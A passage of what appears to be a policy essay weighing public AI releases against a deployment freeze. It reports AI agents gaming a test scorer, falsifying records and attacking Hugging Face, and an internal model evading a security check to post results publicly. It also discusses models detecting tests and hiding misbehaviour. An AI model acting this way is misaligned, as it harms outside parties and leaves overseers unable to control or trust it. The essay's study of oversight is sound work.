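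The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material. OpenAI therefore learned a lot about a Russian operation and comparatively little about new dangers in its model. Such discoveries are a benefit of having a popular product, but they are little help in predicting what the next model will do. They are also limited to what one company can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation.

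### Chatbots' answers about voting

Outsiders found errors in chatbots' advice to American voters. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, a US nonprofit commissioned a test of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers asked questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, as were one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14%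 for the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) brought the study to a wide audience through the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In NPR's own test, reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters pressed them, often just by saying they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative.

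Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to draw out a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic pointed out that the nonprofit had run part of its study through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit answered that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results. Anthropic also said that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on voting advice, and that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations in a September sample. That figure doesn't cover questions about deadlines or registration, which Claude answered badly. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers,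 and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not reply.

The companies had long had reason to expect this failure. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five AI models on common election questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Those testers also used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots, according to an article in the Las Vegas Sun. The problem remained after more than two years of public use and an early warning from outside. Because the two studies used different questions and graders, they can't show how much accuracy improved in between.

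Even within 2026, the error rate depended heavily on the test. Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Wilkins (2026) described in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%.

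None of these figures shows whether chatbots left voters worse informed, because that depends on what the same people would have read otherwise. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but he was no longer so sure. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) attempted a comparison with search engines. Chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time in that test, and one expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

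A voter given a wrong deadline could lose the chance to vote, but neither study counted how many did. The nonprofit's researchers didn't observe the public. They needed working products connected to the live web during a real campaign, and a developer could have provided those products through a restricted release. A freeze that still gave outside researchers access would therefore not have prevented this kind of test.

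### The deaths of Character.AI users

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used it to talk to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, noticed in 2023 that he had quit basketball, was getting worse grades and was spending his time alone in his room. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. According to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Garcia learned about the chatbot only after he died by suicide in February 2024.

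Garcia sued, and a federal judge rejected the company's request to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Other families also sued, including the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who filed a wrongful-death claim in Denver in September 2025, according to The Washington Post (2026). Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings.

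The company had already announced the ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, and a system for checking users' ages, in October 2025, as lawsuits mounted and the Federal Trade Commission investigated chatbots' effects on children. The families' lawyers worried about what would happen to young users who had become dependent on the chatbots and suddenly lost them. Gans's model does not include this form of irreversibility, in which a company can switch off a service but might hurt the people it means to protect by doing so.

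These cases revealed a possible danger, but they can't be used to measure it. Because of the settlements, no court will decide in these cases whether the chatbots caused the deaths. OpenAI faces similar suits and has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. A July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions. In a group that large, some would have died by suicide even without the chatbots. To find out whether companion chatbots increase the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare users with similar teenagers who don't use them, and account for the possibility that unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek out chatbots.

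A more cautious company may have seen some of the risk in advance. The families' lawyers claim that Shazeer and De Freitas left Google after it refused to release a chatbot they had developed there. If so, Google's refusal kept the technology from the public only briefly, because its inventors could take their knowledge elsewhere. A freeze by a single developer could fail in the same way.

### Failures that nobody reports

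How quickly people discover a failure depends largely on who can see it. Any ChatGPT user could recognise the flattery and post an example. A voter who gets a wrong deadline has no reason to doubt it until it is too late, and Setzer's parents could see that something was wrong but didn't know about the chatbot. Many victims of the hackers in Anthropic's report probably couldn't tell that an AI model had been involved. Public use therefore exposes harms fastest when they are obvious to the user, and those harms may well be the least dangerous.

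Slow and diffuse harms, such as making many lonely people slightly lonelier, may produce no incident to report. To detect them, a company would have to follow users for years and compare them with people who used something else.

Developers also choose which misuse to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. That is reasonable for a warning to other defenders, but nobody can use the reports to estimate how common misuse is or whether it is rising. Companies also have more interest in publishing the operations they stopped than in describing those they missed. In 2022, OpenAI staff asked what kinds of safety incidents the company might still be failing to detect.

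A method from ecology could roughly estimate how many harmful operations go unnoticed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked animals appear in a second. Suppose that a developer finds 40 harmful operations using its model, an outside team finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer found half of the outside team's 20, so if it finds about half of all operations, there are about 80 in total. Together the teams found 50, so about 30 went unnoticed. This estimate is too low if the same operations are easy for both teams to find, as they probably are, but it would be better than nothing. Some of the data needed already exists. Microsoft, for example, published its own report on the hotel WiFi attacks in July 2026. But companies would have to release full lists of incidents instead of selected cases.

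### Whether the lessons carry over to stronger models

Even a complete record would describe models that companies will soon replace. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this fits OpenAI, whose new systems can differ greatly from anything it has deployed before (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

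The GPT-4o episode partly supports Trager. OpenAI could undo the update in a day because the previous version was still available and did nearly the same job. But the company had expected the update to be fairly subtle. Each component change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the trouble may have come from combining them. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. A change that looks minor to engineers can evidently have large effects on users, so frequent releases help only if someone also monitors how people react.

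Developers could make the steps between released models smaller than they do now. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that a company might deploy successive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during a single training run) instead of "infrequent major model upgrades" (quoted in Willison, 2023). If training continued during a long deployment freeze, the freeze would end with a large jump in the models released, and by Trager's standard past experience would help least with that jump.

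The misuse reports give some idea of how quickly lessons go out of date. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers who fitted AI into their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. By September 2026, AI agents were carrying out or directing most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described. The two companies chose different cases, which may explain part of the contrast. But Anthropic's own findings also changed. In November 2025 it documented one largely autonomous campaign by a suspected state group, and by September 2026 it was seeing the same method among every type of attacker it investigated. A developer who took the November campaign seriously would have been fairly well prepared for the attacks of 2026, which would have badly surprised anyone who had planned for the typical case of 2025.

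All of this assumes that people can recover from a failure and use what they learned. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a sufficiently capable model that pursues aims its developers did not intend could pose an extreme risk even in a restricted and scaled-back deployment. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model did nothing to prevent it. A much stronger system might copy itself elsewhere, or do irreparable damage before anyone reacted. People would then learn nothing useful from its first serious failure, and experience with weaker models would not have prepared them for it, because those models weren't able to fail in that way.

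A clean record is not very reassuring if a model can tell when people are watching and hide its dangerous behavior, however many people use it. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, then sees it behave well for a year. If a dangerous model would have had only a 10% chance of getting through the year without a visible failure, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If it would have had a 95% chance, because it was waiting for a better opportunity, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

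The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this argument in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He expects abrupt changes after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat, and thinks several past OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, may already have been such changes. He still supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided companies use it partly "to figure out when to stop". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has questioned whether OpenAI would stop. He wrote on X that its 2025 account of iterative deployment seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would hold anything back.

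Those who believe in continuous progress reply that a system able to escape all control won't appear without warning. Weaker systems with similar faults should come first and clumsily try to deceive people or evade restrictions. Developers would catch some of these attempts, correct the training and build better monitoring for the next model. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, the safeguards need to improve only slightly each time, and the first failure of any new kind should be small enough to survive.

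"Slightly" is hard to define. Researchers can measure how far a new model's behaviour has moved from an old one's with KL divergence, which is large when the new model often does things that the old one rarely did. Two models might behave identically except in one situation in a million, where the new model always takes a harmful action that the old one took one time in a thousand. The divergence in that situation is ln(1000), or about 6.9, but the average over all situations is only about 0.000007. The models are almost the same by this measure, but the difference could be catastrophic if the rare situation is an opportunity to escape.

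The continuity reply is convincing for misuse and for faults like sycophancy, because users and criminals keep testing each model and have no reason to wait for a later one. It is less convincing for deliberate deception, because a model that gets better at everything else will presumably get better at concealment too. Early, clumsy attempts at deception would be the best warning, but developers would have to notice them before models become capable enough to hide them.

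Continuity alone does not require public release either. Under a plan called Bumpers, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers look for signs of misalignment, correct them and repeat until they find no more. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. Monitoring after release is an additional safeguard that can prompt developers to correct a model again, and it covers use inside the company as well as by customers. A deployment freeze would remove customer use from this process but leave most of the cycle in place.

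## What developers can learn without public release

During a deployment freeze, a developer could still test its new models and let its own staff use them. Tests and staff use have exposed some of the most serious AI failures on record, so developers would still collect much of the evidence about such failures. Some of the danger would also remain. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which a stop on releases would not have prevented.

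### Tests, and models that suspect them

Outsiders examine many models before the public can use them. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models. Outside groups studied how well GPT-5 could hack and how readily it would deceive the people overseeing it, among other things.

Tests work best for finding out what a model can do. A model that finds a working attack on a web browser during a test has that skill, whether or not it treated the exercise as real. Testers can also do things ordinary customers can't, such as asking the same question a thousand times or removing a model's safeguards to see what it does without them.

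Finding out what a model would choose to do is harder. A test is usually shorter and tidier than real work, and a model may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) summarises earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The two organisations showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. They also found that, as training by trial and reward continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

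Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 trials and mentions in 960 of them that it might be in a test. That suspicion may not be why it behaved well. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and a cautious model might do so during real work too. If the model were just as suspicious with real users, it would have no reason to treat them differently, and its test results would be a fair guide to its behaviour. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work and behaves worse in real work. To rule that out, a developer needs to know how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one, which the developer can measure when its own staff use the model for their work.

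Until the developer has measured that, testers can't know how many of the 1,000 trials to count. If every trial counts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. If only the 40 trials without any stated suspicion count, the limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may make the AI look safer than it is, since it could suspect a test without saying so in writing. Evaluation awareness therefore lowers the detection probability in Gans's model, but only for harms that an AI can choose to withhold.

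Besides improving their tests, developers can study models in use. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation can use real tasks, so they don't depend on realistic simulations. They require people to use the model, but those people can be the developer's own staff.

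### A model that only OpenAI's staff could use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff used an unreleased model under monitoring. OpenAI had built the model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The staff soon saw failures that the company's tests had missed, mostly because the model was so persistent. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, whereas this one often looked for a way around it.

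In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. It was told to report the result only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest rules instead and submitted an entry on a public website, getting past restrictions that should have kept it off the internet. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of these came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

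The leak did no obvious harm, and the contestants presumably welcomed it. But it made an unreleased model's work public, and a competitor's model used it. Internal deployment restricts who can give a model instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's effects will stay inside the company.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check, and said it was doing so both to the user and in its own reasoning. OpenAI concluded that in a long task, steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

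OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then retested the model in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again. It also reported that improving the model's results on tests built from real incidents made it behave more safely in use.

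OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but it involved no public release. Staff found the failures on real tasks, and OpenAI paused, repaired and restored the model before any customer could use it. The case is good evidence for trying a model on real work in stages and against relying on tests alone. It would count against a freeze only if the freeze banned internal deployment.

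Customers might well have found further failures, but OpenAI's account gives no example of one. It also gives no figures for how many people used the model, how often it misbehaved or what share of bad actions the new monitor caught, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many failures remain.

OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. It published that statement on 20 July, the same day its staff found evidence that OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face earlier in the month. The statement may have been true of the staff sessions it covered, because the attack came from a separate set of tests, but a developer can report only the failures it has noticed.

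### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale by late August, and an internal research prototype, which led the attack.

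*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs most of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of them, usually ones that had been given impossible tasks by mistake, found a way to communicate. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to get the test's automatic scorer to pass them anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

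The agents had worked out how to produce passing answers within hours of finding one another, and they spent most of their later effort making those answers look honest. Many press reports had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 active in the group while it was gathering pace quickly took part, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

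Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and the company publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had by then called in the FBI. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight,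 some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI extended its monitoring across its research systems and began examining agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely. It also strengthened the barriers between models under test and the internet, and added faster ways to stop a test that goes wrong.

A deployment freeze would have changed almost none of this. The prototype that led the attack was for internal use only, and the harm came from a test. Laboratory testing can be more dangerous than public use, because testers who want to find the most a model can do have good reason to remove safeguards and provide extra resources. OpenAI acknowledged that these agents ran without the same type of safeguards as its public models, and that some had far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. In Gans's model, the only loss to society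 from a laboratory test is time, so the model leaves out harms like the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also learned something from the attack that it might not have learned from customer use for a long time, since few customers would run thousands of agents side by side on impossible tasks. It found that unintended communication among its agents had risen sharply during training, a warning sign in data that only the developer held. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

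A developer's evidence from internal use may also be unreliable because it consists largely of records of the agents' actions, which agents sometimes falsify. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with these records, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer, with no sign that it was meant to fool people. Hugging Face could check what had happened against its own systems, but when a failure stays inside the developer, there may be no second set of records.

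In May 2026, before the Hugging Face case, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to hide what they had done. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies it studied had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", which are small unauthorised operations in pursuit of a model's own goals. METR reached that conclusion largely by studying models inside the companies.

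### What staff and testers would miss

A large developer could find many rare failures without releasing a model to customers, provided that it notices them, because its employees can generate enough conversations. If 5,000 employees each held 50 conversations a day with a new model, that would make 250,000 a day, and a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about every four days. Agents working in parallel would add far more conversations.

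A lack of variety among users is harder to make up for. If a failure affects only 13-year-olds, or only people asking about elections in Spanish, a million conversations with software engineers may never reveal it. If a freeze allowed restricted release, developers could recruit volunteers from such groups, but public users also include people from groups that developers wouldn't think to recruit.

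Misuse is hard to reproduce for similar reasons. Companies can pay people to attack their systems, which works well for testing their own safeguards. METR placed a staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to attack its internal monitoring, and in October 2026 announced the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses. But paid attackers don't need to make money from a crime or choose victims, so they can show that a safeguard fails but not what criminals will do next.

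Internal evidence is strongest for problems caused by the model itself. Developers can read the model's full reasoning, give it tasks that last for days and compare versions from different stages of training, while customers usually see much less.

| Question | Tests and internal use | Public use |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Strong evidence, often before anyone is harmed | Patchy evidence, since it depends on what people happen to try |
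| Does the model evade control? | Strong if monitoring is good, though models may suspect tests or alter records | Real tasks in great variety, but outsiders rarely see the model's reasoning |
| How will criminals use it? | Weak, because paid attackers have different aims | Strong, but often only after the harm |
| How does it affect people over months or years? | Almost none | Some, if researchers follow users over time |
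| Who can report a failure? | Mostly the developer | Anyone who notices it |

A freeze would therefore deprive developers of relatively little evidence about loss of control, but much more about crime and the effects on ordinary users. This weakens the common defense of iterative deployment as preparation for much more dangerous systems, because the most useful evidence about those systems may come from inside the company.

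### Who gets to hear of an internal failure

Anyone could post an example when GPT-4o began flattering people, but after an internal failure, the developer usually decides what the public learns and when. OpenAI kept much of that control even after the attack on Hugging Face. At a media event on 23 July, OpenAI's Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. The next day, the company promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing resources to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

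Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on 26 August and contained no code. Forlini noted that it also left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, which outsiders would need to judge how far those instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Some caution is reasonable because a detailed account of an attack can help the next attacker, but Hugging Face disclosed more despite facing the same risk.

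The public might never have learned of these events if they had not affected anyone outside the company. The events that led to the attack began in May, but OpenAI staff did not describe them publicly until August, at the Black Hat security conference. The internal failures that the public hears about are therefore probably skewed towards those that affected outsiders. This bias would matter more if a freeze kept more powerful models inside companies for longer.

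On 28 July METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. According to The Decoder, METR thought investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, the developer would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR wanted investigators to establish what had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

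The investigation at OpenAI met only part of this standard. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company without pay and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could state whether important evidence was missing, and they reported that almost none was.

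Even so, they produced a 91-page analysis that corrected the common account of why the agents had attacked. Public exposure alone would not have corrected it, because Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not their reasoning. For incidents of this kind, a good independent investigation can reveal more than a public release would. But somebody has to notice the incident first, and this investigation also needed OpenAI's consent.

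### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could find failures earlier if they worked inside the company all the time. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to such embedded evaluators, and Altman promised something similar for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they would have access comparable to an employee's, letting them watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

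Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR was the first to receive employee-like access at the company. Anthropic wanted to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know, without publishing information that could help criminals or competitors. Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) summarises the terms. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and can demand redactions only in categories set in advance, and METR may publicly dispute them. Neely points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into each category.

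In its November 2026 reports, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the gaps.

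Some of those conclusions were unwelcome to Anthropic. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Customers could not have learned this by using Claude.

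METR had worked under weaker terms shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Evaluators who see more secrets will presumably have more of their evidence redacted, so the share of a report that reaches the public is a poor measure of the report's usefulness. But readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the evaluators, and other developers can learn little from it about preventing the same failure.

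OpenAI announced its own scheme, with four organisations taking part, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

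METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Comparing METR's full list of misbehaviour with OpenAI's would allow the same overlap estimate as for misuse. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work.

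Several researchers thought the scheme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

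Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole arrangement. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. He also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The lack of authority is a serious flaw if evaluators are supposed to stop a dangerous project. It matters less if their job is to find things out, and the November reports suggest that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions. But a company that can end the arrangement at will could do so just when the findings matter most. Outside testing is also voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising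 AI transparency concerns*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will study at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models but may not publish results about such models. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. The publication restriction would matter far more during a deployment freeze, because every new model would be internal-only. Transluce could publish nothing about these models, and the public could not examine them for itself.

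Developers often arrange outside testing shortly before a launch, so a freeze could also remove their usual occasion for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how to avoid that problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed each company as a whole. It designed the method to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. The companies took part voluntarily and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Drafters of a freeze could require such assessments and guarantee evaluators the right to publish their conclusions about unreleased models.

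## Cases of restricted, delayed and suspended release

No government has stopped new AI releases across the whole industry, but companies have held back individual models, and authorities in Italy and the United States have each forced a company to withdraw one. These cases are the closest thing to a trial of a deployment freeze, although all were short or partial.

| Model | What people went without | What continued | How it ended |
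|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The full version, February to November 2019 | Training; use of smaller versions | OpenAI published the full version |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Access from Italy, 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Training; use in other countries | OpenAI changed its privacy and age controls |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release, from April 2026 | Model development; use by selected defenders | On 9 June Anthropic released a similar model with its hacking skills blocked |
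| Claude Fable 5 | All access, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Use of Anthropic's other models | Anthropic added a filter and the US lifted its order |
| GPT-5.6 | General release, for about two weeks to 9 July 2026 | A limited preview | OpenAI launched it widely |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release, for about four weeks to 3 September 2026 | Use of older models, while OpenAI paused some internal work | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards |
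| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model, which OpenAI cancelled on 28 September 2026 | Use of GPT-6 Astra; work on later models | OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

### GPT-2 and the argument over caution

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. A few news outlets got limited access to a demonstration. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November. The plan did not limit training, and the far larger GPT-3 followed in 2020.

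OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study the risk. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the full model's text 6.9 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.7 for the next largest version, so by that measure the full model was little more dangerous. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

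Two computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy of the full GPT-2 in August, having trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months rather than nine.

Many academics thought even that was too long. Nolan recalls that some accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt, and that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging it to release the model. OpenAI later came to agree in part, and in 2025 it attributed its caution to its earlier belief in a sudden leap to AGI.

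Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, rejected that account. He said that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden progress, and that OpenAI had followed iterative deployment by releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing what it learned at each one. Many security experts had thanked the company at the time.

The dates support Brundage's account of what OpenAI did, though they don't show what its staff believed. He is also right that the decision shouldn't be judged by its outcome. If a company delays a release because of a 5% risk of serious harm, the delay will look unnecessary 95% of the time. Releasing GPT-2 was also irreversible, since anyone could download and keep the weights. In Gans's model, a slower start is best when a release can't be undone, provided the planner expects the technology to be beneficial on balance.

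However, OpenAI began by giving everyone a weak model, whereas the staged release Gans describes gives the full technology to a small share of society. Experience with the small versions was useful only if the full model's risks were similar.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italian users' data. It objected to a recent data leak, to OpenAI's use of personal data for training without a clear legal basis, and to the lack of any check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept offering it elsewhere. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

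In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky treated the sudden block as a natural experiment. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

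Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose figures had moved in step with Italy's before the block, and found a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass it. They concluded that users quickly found ways past the restriction, but that the effort disrupted their work.

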